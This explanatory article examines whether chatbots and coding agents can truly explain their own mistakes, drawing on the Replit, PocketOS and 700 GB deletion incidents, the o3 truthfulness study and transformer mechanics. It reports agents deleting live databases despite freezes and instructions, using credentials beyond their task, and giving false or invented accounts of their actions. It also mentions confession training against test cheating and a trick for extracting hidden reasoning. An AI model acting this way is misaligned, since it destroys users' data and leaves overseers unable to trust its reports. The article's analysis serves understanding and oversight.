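# When a chatbot explains its own error: rereading the transcript versus introspection

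## What happens when a chatbot is asked why it made a mistake?

A chatbot answers written messages using a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. An AI agent is such a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or changing files. Both make mistakes, and users who notice one tend to ask the system why it happened. The system nearly always answers, usually in the first person and often with an apology. Its answer may be based on the text of the conversation, on some access to the internal computation that went wrong, or on neither, and users can't tell which from the wording alone. The answer counts as introspection if it depends on the internal state itself, and as a reconstruction from the transcript (the written record of the session) if any careful reader of the same conversation could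 have written it.

In one case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did this during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing that, according to SaaStr's published account, included eleven warnings in capital letters.

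Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's exchange with the agent. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent answered that it had, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin pressed for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the severity of the damage at 95 out of 100.

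The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback, Replit's function for returning a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data because the agent had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

This information was public. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described how each saved checkpoint of a Replit project now captured the database along with the code, and The Stack found the same in Replit's quick-start guide. But the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, according to SaaStr, and the feature was probably too new to appear in the models' training data. SaaStr calls the statement deception, but the known facts are at least as consistent with confabulation,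 a sincere-sounding statement that fills a gap in knowledge with something plausible. On this reading, the model had no information about the backups and produced the sort of sentence that usually follows the loss of a production database. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Lemkin did not publish the full prompts or the whole sequence of events.

Either way, the agent's explanation was new text, generated after the event in response to a question. Lemkin's question also influenced the answer, since it already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the confession repeated all three. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

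### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text in short chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is often several. To write an answer, the model runs all the tokens so far through its layers in a sequence of calculations called a forward pass, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

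During each pass, every layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. If anything in a model corresponds to mistaking one server for another, or to hesitating between two commands, it is in these hidden states. The transcript preserves very little of them. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent probability to a token that begins a delete command and 45 percent to one that begins a harmless inspection. If the software picks the delete command, the transcript looks the same as it would if that probability had been 99 percent.

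Many current models also write a reasoning trace, working through the problem in words before they answer or act. The trace consists of tokens that the model produces in the same way as any other text. It is distinct from the hidden states, though the two are easy to confuse.

The model's context window is all the text it can use at a given moment, including instructions, earlier messages and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. OpenAI uses the term for the maximum number of tokens that fit into one request.

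To delete a database, a model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the command to run. Ordinary software around the model then executes the command and adds the result to the text. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes an agent as a fairly simple program that runs in a loop, prompting the model for the next action, executing it, and including what happened in the next prompt. An agent that works for an hour may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

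The model keeps nothing of its own between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. Both companies can store the history on their servers instead, but they still supply the conversation to the model. When OpenAI does this, it bills all the earlier tokens as new input.

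Replit's checkpoints save the agent's conversation along with the code and data. When a user restores a checkpoint, Soto writes, the agent has only the information it had at that time. Rolling back to a moment before a deletion presumably removes the deletion from the agent's history too. If the user then asked about the deletion, the model would have no record of it.

The model may not have written the earlier assistant messages in a conversation. Anthropic tells developers that they may write these messages themselves. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke in which the developer supplies the line "Who's there?" on the model's behalf. If a user later asks the model why it said that, it can give a good reason for a line it never produced.

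When Lemkin asked about the deletion, Replit's software would have sent a model some version of the session so far, followed by his question, and the model would have generated an answer token by token. That version may have been incomplete, because software often replaces older messages with a summary in long sessions. The model also recomputes hidden states for the old text when it processes the new question. Whether this gives it any access to the original computation is a harder question than it looks.

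### Events, recorded reasons and inner states

An account of an error usually mixes statements that need quite different evidence, as a more recent incident illustrates. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, which Railway later restored. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply. Landymore quotes from it at length in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*.

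| Statement about | Examples | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An event | "I ran a destructive action without being asked"; the Replit agent's claim to have destroyed all database versions | The tool log (the software's own record of each action and its result), the provider's records, the actual state of the backups |
| A recorded reason | "I wrote that this was the test server" (an invented example) | A passage in the reasoning trace or a message, dating from before the action |
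| An inner state | "I panicked"; "I assumed"; "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" | Measurements of the hidden states, or reruns of the session with the suspected cause changed |

Statements about events are the easiest to check, but they can still be wrong, as the Replit agent's claim about the database versions was. Some are statements that something did not happen. For example, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and anyone with a complete log could check whether it ever opened the relevant page.

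The same agent also quoted its instructions. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reproduces the passage, which forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code. The agent had deleted a storage volume through a cloud provider's interface, which is not a git command. The quotation may well be accurate, and comparing it with the context window would show whether it is. But the claim that the agent broke this rule depends on a generous interpretation of it. The agent's broader claim to have violated every principle it was given deserves the same caution, because it may overstate what the agent did wrong.

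When a chatbot gives a reason for its error, it matters whether the reason was recorded before or after the action. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only the staging environment. If its reasoning trace contained that guess before the deletion, the sentence reports something on the record. If the guess first appeared in the reply to Crane, the sentence is a claim about an inner state that no record supports. Landymore and Live Science quote only what the agent wrote afterwards, so they don't show which happened. Even a reason that appears in the trace may not have caused the action.

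"I panicked" is the hardest explanation to assess, because it is unclear what in the hidden states of Replit's agent would count as panic. According to SaaStr, the agent ran its destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. A counterfactual experiment could test the more modest claim that the empty results contributed to the error, without relying on the agent's word. An engineer with the full session could rerun it many times from just before those queries, with empty results in half the runs and normal results in the other half. If deletions were much more frequent after empty results, then those results contributed to the error, whatever one calls the agent's state in between.

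Published accounts have meanwhile repeated the word "panicked". SaaStr puts it in quotation marks but uses it to explain the deletion, and Fortune lists panic, along with the unauthorized commands, among the things the agent "admitted". A log could confirm that the agent ran the commands, but nobody has offered comparable evidence that it panicked.

### The case against asking

Some writers conclude that asking a model why it made a mistake is not worthwhile. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing from before ChatGPT could search the web, lists believing that an AI can explain itself as one of three reliable ways to get a falsehood out of it. The article describes asking a chatbot to rate fantasy characters on the scale used to rank chess players, and then to explain the ratings. According to the article, the explanations were plausible nonsense, unconnected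 to whatever had generated the numbers, because the system has no way of knowing what its decisions were and only writes new text to satisfy the new request.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the argument more carefully. To explain an earlier output, the software runs the model again, predicting one token after another. A true explanation of the mechanism behind that output would have to refer to the training data, the model's parameters or the activations (the hidden states) involved in producing it. Sarkar argues that if the model cannot draw on that information while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single message does not help either. The two may be more consistent with each other, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism.

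Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" for such texts, because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain, and gives an example of the harm they do. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which assured them that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Lemkin did much the same when he asked the agent that had deleted his database whether he could get the data back.

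Sarkar accepts that these texts can be useful. People rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons either, and users mostly need to know whether an output is right and how to fix it if it is not. For a spreadsheet formula, a description of what the formula does is more useful than an account of the model's internals. Sarkar would have chatbots reply that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the earlier answer, labelled as arguments.

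The weak point is the "if". E certainly comes from another run of the model, but that does not mean the new run has no access to anything relevant in the old one. Sarkar cites several studies in which models misdescribed the reasons for their answers. Those results are strong evidence against trusting such explanations, but they do not show that access is impossible, since a model could have some access and use it poorly, or have access to only some states.

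A chatbot can correctly identify its mistake even if it has no access to the computation that produced it, so One Useful Thing's claim that asking guarantees a lie is too strong. Suppose a chatbot drops a minus sign in the third line of a calculation and gets the wrong total. When asked what went wrong, it can reread the calculation and point to the missing sign, as could anyone else with the same page. That explanation is correct about where the calculation failed, and it goes beyond the evidence only if the chatbot adds that it was careless or in a hurry.

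Sceptics could fairly say that, in training, developers had rewarded explanations for sounding right, with little attention to whether they matched what the model had done. That has begun to change. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar describe training models to produce a second output, called a "confession", and rewarding it solely for honesty. A model that cheated on the main task keeps its reward for the task and can earn another for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI argues that this should work because confessions are easy to write and to verify, since a model that hacked a test can show how it did so. Because such evidence concerns what the model did, the method looks most promising for statements about events. It is less clear how anyone would score a model's claim that it panicked.

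Sceptics mainly claim that a chatbot explaining its mistake has only the text of the conversation to go on. Assessing that claim requires an understanding of how models compute and experiments that separate introspection from skilled reading. The claim matters more for some explanations than for others, since the text may be enough to explain a dropped minus sign but may contain no evidence for a statement like "I panicked".

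## What can the model see when it writes the explanation, and what is missing?

If a chatbot has only text to go on, its explanation depends on what is in its context window, which usually differs from what the user sees on screen. The software gives the model instructions and reasoning that the user never sees. It also removes older messages and results from the model's input, though the user can often still scroll back to them.

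### Instructions, messages and tool results

The context window normally opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer writes and users rarely see. A model can quote these instructions when it explains an error, as the PocketOS agent did, but it can't tell from reading them what effect they had. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. It withdrew the line on 20 April. If a user had asked during those four days why the model's code had got worse, the model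 would have had the responsible line in its context window, but Anthropic's engineers could read the same line and still had to rerun tests to find its effect.

Until a session grows long, the model can normally also see the visible messages, word for word, and the tool calls with their results. The tool calls and results are its best evidence of what happened.

Old tool results are often the first content removed from the model's context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional function that clears them once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The older calls stay unless the developer chooses to clear them too. A model may therefore see that it queried a database an hour ago but not what the query returned. It could report the query accurately, but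 it would have to guess the result.

The clearing happens on Anthropic's servers just before the text reaches the model, and the developer's software still holds the full history. Someone with the tool log can therefore check a statement that the model could not check.

### Reasoning from this turn and from earlier ones

Anthropic's *Thinking* treats a series of tool calls as a single turn, which ends only when the model completes its response. During that turn, the model can see its own reasoning trace. Anthropic requires developers to send the reasoning back with each tool result, and OpenAI tells them to do the same.

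When the user asks "Why did you do that?", the question starts a new turn, and the reasoning that led to the error now belongs to an earlier one. Whether the model can still see that reasoning depends on the provider's rules for earlier turns.

Until recently, models usually could not see their reasoning from earlier turns. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* stated that the company's interface automatically removed it. Anthropic still does this for its older Opus and Sonnet models and for Haiku models up to 4.5. By default, it now keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns for Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all the Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, whose models by default receive whatever earlier reasoning is available, while its older models receive none. A field in each response shows the developer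 which rule applied.

The models behind Replit's agent belong to the older group, so under the default settings, any reasoning before it deleted the database would have been gone by the time Lemkin asked about the deletion. The PocketOS agent, which also deleted a database, ran on Opus 4.6. That model keeps earlier reasoning if the developer has turned reasoning on and the software sends it back, so when the agent wrote that it had "guessed", it may have been rereading a guess it had written down.

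When a chatbot cites its earlier reasoning as evidence, users mostly can't check the citation, because the providers hide the full reasoning from them. At best, they can compare the citation with a summary. Anthropic returns the full trace only in encrypted form. A different model writes the readable summary, which is off by default on the newest models. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning either, though developers can request a summary.

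Asking the model to write out its reasoning may not help. Anthropic warns that several current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, might refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in a reply. The company says it is concerned about distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's output without permission. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, people could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it.

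The defence against this can also remove a model's reasoning after innocent edits. Anthropic's developer page of the same title, *Preserved thinking*, explains that on the newest models each piece of reasoning is tied to everything before it. If a developer's software changes an earlier message, the request may fail, or the interface may drop the reasoning and let the model answer without it. Developers who delete a password from the history have to delete all the reasoning after the place where it first appears. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI has applied a similar check that removes the reasoning after an old tool result if a developer rewrites that result.

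### Summaries and saved memory

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, many products use compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary itself. In an example on Anthropic's *Context editing* page, compaction reduces a history of more than fifty exchanges from close to 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand.

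Under that version's default instructions, the summary should cover decisions and their rationale, errors and how the model resolved them, and failed approaches. A summary may therefore include a reason for an action that later turns out to be a mistake. But the model wrote that reason after the action, while condensing the session. If it later repeats the reason, its explanation appears to rest on a record, but that record is itself a post-hoc explanation. Developers can also assign the summary to a cheaper model, so the reason may come from a model that did none of the work.

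Anthropic says this kind of compaction is less suited to tasks that require precise recall of early details. A newer version can keep the most recent turns word for word and, under some conditions, the reasoning behind them. The transcript may then contain the full record of an error made a few minutes ago, but at most a line in the summary about one made at the start of the session.

OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to read. A model could base its explanation on this item, and users would not be able to trace the source.

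Products shorten long sessions in different ways, so two that run the same model can leave it with quite different evidence about the same mistake. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that Docker's agent summarises a session once it fills about 90 percent of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that the institute's testing software can summarise a session, remove items such as tool results and reasoning, or simply trim it.

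The model has saved memory only if the developer has switched it on. In Anthropic's version, the model writes notes to files that it can open later, and it receives an automatic warning to save anything important before the software clears old results. As with a reasoning trace, a note is evidence of the model's reasons only if the model wrote it before the error.

### Causes that leave no text

Even a complete transcript would leave out some causes of an error, the largest of which is training. For example, Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. A transcript would show the long answers but not how training produced the verbosity. A model can repeat what it has read about its own training, but any other reader could have the same general knowledge.

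Chance also plays a part, because the software picks each token by a random draw. Anthropic no longer lets developers adjust this draw on its newest models. The fixed setting limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 99 percent of the probability, which excludes only very unlikely ones. The same prompt can therefore lead to a disaster in one run and an uneventful session in the next, but a model asked about the disaster can read only the run in which it happened.

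Providers also run filters outside the model that can stop a response, hide part of the reasoning for safety reasons, or pass the conversation to a different model. If a user asks a chatbot why it suddenly refused a request, it might cite a principle when in fact a separate program had intervened.

Files can reach the model incomplete. Docker, for example, lets developers trim individual tool results. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file after the software has cut off the second half, which contained a warning about the live database. If the software marks the cut, the agent can say that it saw only part of the file. Otherwise, the agent will explain its mistake as though it had read the whole file, and may say it missed the warning through carelessness.

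The provider may also have changed a setting. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic's interface writes the effort level into the prompt, so the model may have some indication of the current setting. But nothing in a new session would have shown that the setting had been higher the week before.

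### When a different model made the mistake

The model that explains an error may not be the one that made it. In August 2026, developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that the AI agents he used left unneeded files in /tmp, a folder for temporary data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up afterwards. Fable then started a new copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software judged the task risky and moved it to a less capable model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.

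*Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes what happened next. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise /tmp and Guillemot's home directory as places it must not delete, and the test passed. Opus 4.8 then ran a cleanup step to remove the leftover test files, but this step reused a variable that still held the path of the home directory. By the time Guillemot stopped the process, it had deleted 700 GB, including a week of work. The /tmp folder was untouched.

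If Guillemot had asked for an explanation at that point, and Opus 4.8 was still answering, it would have been explaining its own fatal mistake without part of the background. Under the rules Anthropic now publishes, Opus 4.8 cannot read the reasoning of Fable 5 or Opus 5. It could have read their messages and code, but not Fable's reasoning about how to make the script safe.

If the session had gone back to Fable 5, that model might have had the fuller record, because it can read reasoning from Opus 4.8. It would also have been explaining another model's mistake, quite possibly in the first person ("I reused the variable"), because earlier replies appear in the history as the assistant's own, whichever model wrote them.

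Either model could probably have found the immediate cause, since the reused variable was visible in the code. A claim about what the model was thinking when it reused the variable would be much weaker coming from Fable 5, which was not running at the time.

Users may not notice such a switch. Anthropic notes that a router (software that chooses a model for each request) or a fallback after a refusal can change the model without the developer's code requesting it. After a refusal, none of the permitted replacement models can read the reasoning of the model that refused. The interface lists dropped reasoning in a response field that the developer's software can read. OpenAI likewise removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. 机器之心 mentions a developer who wrote a script that pauses the session whenever it detects a downgrade.

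### What happens when the reasoning is gone

The best-known study of invented explanations dates from when OpenAI's models did not keep earlier reasoning. In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, on a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Human testers and AI agents held more than a thousand conversations with the model, and Transluce then used an AI-assisted tool to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour.

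The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

o3 also made excuses when its results were wrong. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 eventually claimed that it had checked its answer with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a typing mistake. It then said that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard problem, and that it could not recover the number because it had already closed the program.

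Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was that training rewards correct answers, which may encourage guessing. Another was that o3's earlier reasoning had been discarded. When a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model could see the number in its earlier reply but not the reasoning that had produced it, so it lacked the facts it needed to answer truthfully.

This was a hypothesis, and it explains why the model lacked information about its earlier work better than it explains why the model made up a story. The conversation contained no tool calls, so a careful reader of the same text could have concluded that the model had probably not run any code. The model could also have replied that it no longer knew how it had reached the number. Something else, most likely in its training, must have made a story about a laptop more probable than that reply.

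Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to explain its errors, keeping its earlier reasoning in half the runs and removing it in the other half, and then comparing both sets of explanations with the original traces. Later experiments have kept and removed reasoning this way, but they measured consistency or task success rather than whether explanations were true.

The closest study is *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026). In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. If the software discards a chatbot's reasoning after each turn, the chatbot keeps no record of its word between turns. In the paper's short proof, the visible conversation fits two different words, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. A model that reads only the conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word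 it "chose", so its reply cannot be reliably correct for both.

To test this, the researchers stopped games partway and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. A model with a fixed word should confirm that word and reject the rest. Standard chatbots failed regardless of size. Keeping the private reasoning was enough in principle to solve the problem, but Baldelli and colleagues consider this impractical because the reasoning grows so long.

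When a model names its "secret word" in such a game, it produces a word that fits the visible conversation and presents it as one it chose earlier, which is close to what o3 did. A model could do the same when it gives a reason for an error, if the software has removed the trace that contained the original reason.

Losing the reasoning also affects how well agents work, but the effect varies widely between models. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, gave eight openly available models tasks that required several rounds of tool use. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the actions and results. One model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, while another's rose by 3.9. Model size did not predict the effect. A finding about discarded reasoning in o3 may therefore not carry over to other models.

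Some models make up for the lost reasoning by reasoning again. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when it could see its earlier reasoning and about 8,300 when it could not. But in one set of runs in *Think or Remember* (2026), the median amount of new reasoning fell from 380 tokens per call to one when the software left empty blocks where the earlier reasoning had been. Reasoning again is useful for finishing a task but risky as an explanation, because it may arrive at the same reason as the lost trace or at a better one, and the model has nothing to compare it with.

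A bug caused the same loss in a commercial product. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, the software kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task. Claude kept working, in the company's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The company did not report whether Claude's explanations of its own actions also became less accurate. If a user asked for one in an affected session, Claude could see its edits but had lost most of its reasons for them.

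| Source | Is it usually available to the model? | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Yes, though users rarely see them | Which rules applied, but not whether a rule caused the error |
| Visible messages | Yes, until compaction replaces them | What the user asked for and what the assistant replied |
| Tool calls | Yes, until compaction replaces them | Which actions the model requested |
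| Tool results | Recent ones yes; software may clear or trim older ones | What information came back, as far as the text survives |
| Reasoning from the current turn | Yes, if the model reasoned at all | Reasons the model wrote down before it acted |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | By default on many 2026 models, but not on older ones or after some model switches | The same, if the trace survives; users see at most a summary |
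| Compaction summary | Only in long sessions | An outline of events, and reasons written after the fact |
| Saved memory | Only if the developer has enabled it and the model opens the file | What the model noted, and when |
| Which model acted | Often not stated in the text | The provider's or the software's records can settle it |
| Training, random draws, outside filters | No | Nothing from the transcript alone; these need reruns or the provider's records |

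## Can a model reach its earlier computation, or only the words it left behind?

Suppose the software has removed nothing from the transcript, and the model explaining a mistake is the one that made it. The mistake happened in the model's hidden states. In the usual kind of language model, most of the hidden states behind an earlier answer are still available when the model writes its explanation. Sarkar's argument that chatbots cannot explain themselves assumes that the model can't reach these states, which is largely wrong for this kind of model. The evidence on whether the model uses them is much less encouraging.

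### How a later token reads earlier ones

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. Each layer processes tokens separately except in attention, which is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another, according to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026).

Each layer turns a token's hidden state into three lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what it offers to other tokens, and the value is the content it contributes. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. *Vegas* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, gives the standard formula:

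Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the current token's query, K and V hold the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the keys are long. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

This example uses a text of three tokens, "backup failed why", where "why" is the current token. Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2. Each value has only two, to keep the sum short. The numbers below are invented.

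| Token | Match between its key and the query of "why" | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backup | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| failed | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| why | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum is (0.24, 0.67), so "why" receives mostly the content of "failed". A real model does this with much longer lists, many times in every layer.

At layer 30, the value for "failed" is computed from a hidden state that the 29 layers below have already processed. That value might contain information about which backup failed, or about what usually follows such a failure. When a later token attends to it, the model therefore uses a result of the earlier computation, which may contain much more information than the word itself.

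The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to save time. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes this cache from the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. The weights are the same in every conversation, while the cache is specific to one text.

### Rereading produces the same states

In a decoder-only model, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that the hidden states of past tokens therefore stay the same when new tokens arrive. If the user adds "did it" to the example above, the keys and values of the first three tokens don't change.

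The same holds if the user comes back a day later and the service has deleted the cache, so the software has to run the whole conversation through the model again. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains that this fills the cache for all the input tokens in a single pass, whereas generation fills it one token at a time. Each state depends only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so the new states match the old ones apart from small rounding differences. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, an admittedly speculative essay on what experiences a model might have, points out that no component of the model can detect whether it is generating a text or rereading one.

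A chatbot has no memory between requests, but the model can rebuild its earlier states from the text, and it does so every time the software processes the conversation afresh. This undermines the popular argument that a chatbot loses its thought process at once, so its explanation can match its earlier reasoning only by coincidence.

Others have disputed this in online discussions, but two of their objections fail for models of this type. One is that the earlier tokens now have different positions, which would change the calculation. Adding a question at the end of a conversation doesn't change the positions of the tokens before it. Positions do shift if the software deletes something from the middle. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had to discard an early version of an experiment because deleting a sentence from the prompt had misaligned everything after it.

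In a decoder-only model, later text does not change the states of earlier tokens. The model can still reinterpret an earlier passage, but the new interpretation goes into the states of the later tokens. The other objection, that the model will interpret the earlier text in the light of what came later, therefore fails, though it would hold for a model that reads in both directions. When asked to explain its explanation, the model can draw on its states for both the first answer and the explanation. Contrary to one sceptic's suggestion, it does not have to replay a replay.

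However, anyone with a copy of the model and the full transcript could recompute the hidden states, so they aren't private to the chatbot. They also don't help the chatbot in the Hangman proof by Baldelli and colleagues, because two games with the same visible text have the same hidden states, whichever word the model supposedly chose. If a model does have privileged access to its earlier computation, the advantage must come from having the same weights as the model that wrote the text, not from having been running at the time.

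This matters when the software switches models. When Claude Fable 5 rereads a command that Opus 4.8 wrote, it computes its own states for that command, and these may differ considerably from the states Opus 4.8 computed while writing it.

### What the model cannot recover

A model doesn't have to redo its earlier computation to reconsider it, because the intermediate results are already stored. Sceptics therefore exaggerate the problem when they argue that, since the original token took a full pass through all the layers, the model would have to fit that computation into fewer layers and still have room to write about it. But they are right that there is a limit, because results from the late layers can be read only by late layers, which leaves few layers to use them.

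*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally describes how a new token's state at each layer depends on its own state one layer below and on the stored history. In a 60-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 50 of an earlier token can influence later tokens only from layer 51 upwards. That leaves ten layers to connect it with the user's question and put it into words. Information can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token.

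The final layer's output is not available to later tokens. The software uses it to pick a token, and only that token goes back into the text. So if a model narrowly favoured a delete command over a harmless inspection, the exact probabilities are not in the cache. But the layers just below the final one probably contain signs that both commands were likely, so the model could in principle report truthfully that it had nearly inspected the volume instead.

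The model could not report why deletion was chosen, because the software made the random draw outside the model. Such draws can also produce ordinary errors. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how often something occurred in it. The sampling rules usually excluded the wrong answer, but they left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer the higher probability. When that happened, the false answer came from the draw and not from a miscount, so a user who asked the model why it had miscounted would be asking about the wrong cause.

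Deleting a reasoning trace removes its hidden states along with its words, and changes the states of everything that came after it. When a model first writes an answer, the answer's tokens can attend to the reasoning, and their states may carry some of its content. If the provider later strips out the reasoning, the model recomputes the answer's states without it. So when OpenAI's o3 had to explain where its prime number came from, the answer's states no longer carried even indirect traces of its earlier reasoning.

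### A choice that the model never made

Shkolnikov also tested whether a model can recall a silent decision. The same two models received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Later, they had to say which option they had chosen.

The experimental software wrote the "DONE" itself, so every run reached that point with identical text and therefore identical hidden states. The model could not have chosen option 3 by then in one run and option 7 in another. If it had settled on the same option every time, one would expect its answers to cluster on that option, but they were spread across all ten.

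Shkolnikov then stated the choice in the instructions: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9 percent. When asked for the number listed under that option, both models gave it correctly in all 160 cases. In a further version, the software let a model pick an option at random and added the result to the conversation. The model then kept to that option in about 99 percent of the continuations. The models could therefore remember a secret choice, but the original game contained no such choice for them to remember.

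The models' reasons followed the same pattern. Once a choice was in the text, the models explained that choice. In a control condition, the instructions supplied both the choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models repeated that reason. A user who read only the two explanations could not have told which one reported an earlier reason and which one the model had made up on the spot.

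Shkolnikov uses the result to question some earlier research, in which researchers asked a model about its secret at several points in a game and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. In the new experiment, the answers drifted in much the same way when no choice existed, but hardly drifted when one did.

A model may well settle on something at the moment it has to answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports signs of this. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and looked at its hidden states just before the name. "Soccer" was already prominent there, and the model answered "Soccer". This shows only what the model was about to say, not whether it had chosen soccer when it was told to think of a sport.

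When an agent deletes a database, unlike when a model plays a guessing game, something in the text and the weights makes the delete command likely. The states that reflect this are the same in every rerun, so the agent might be able to recover some of it. It cannot recover any private decision beyond that unless it wrote the decision down in a reasoning trace that still exists.

### Available information that goes unused

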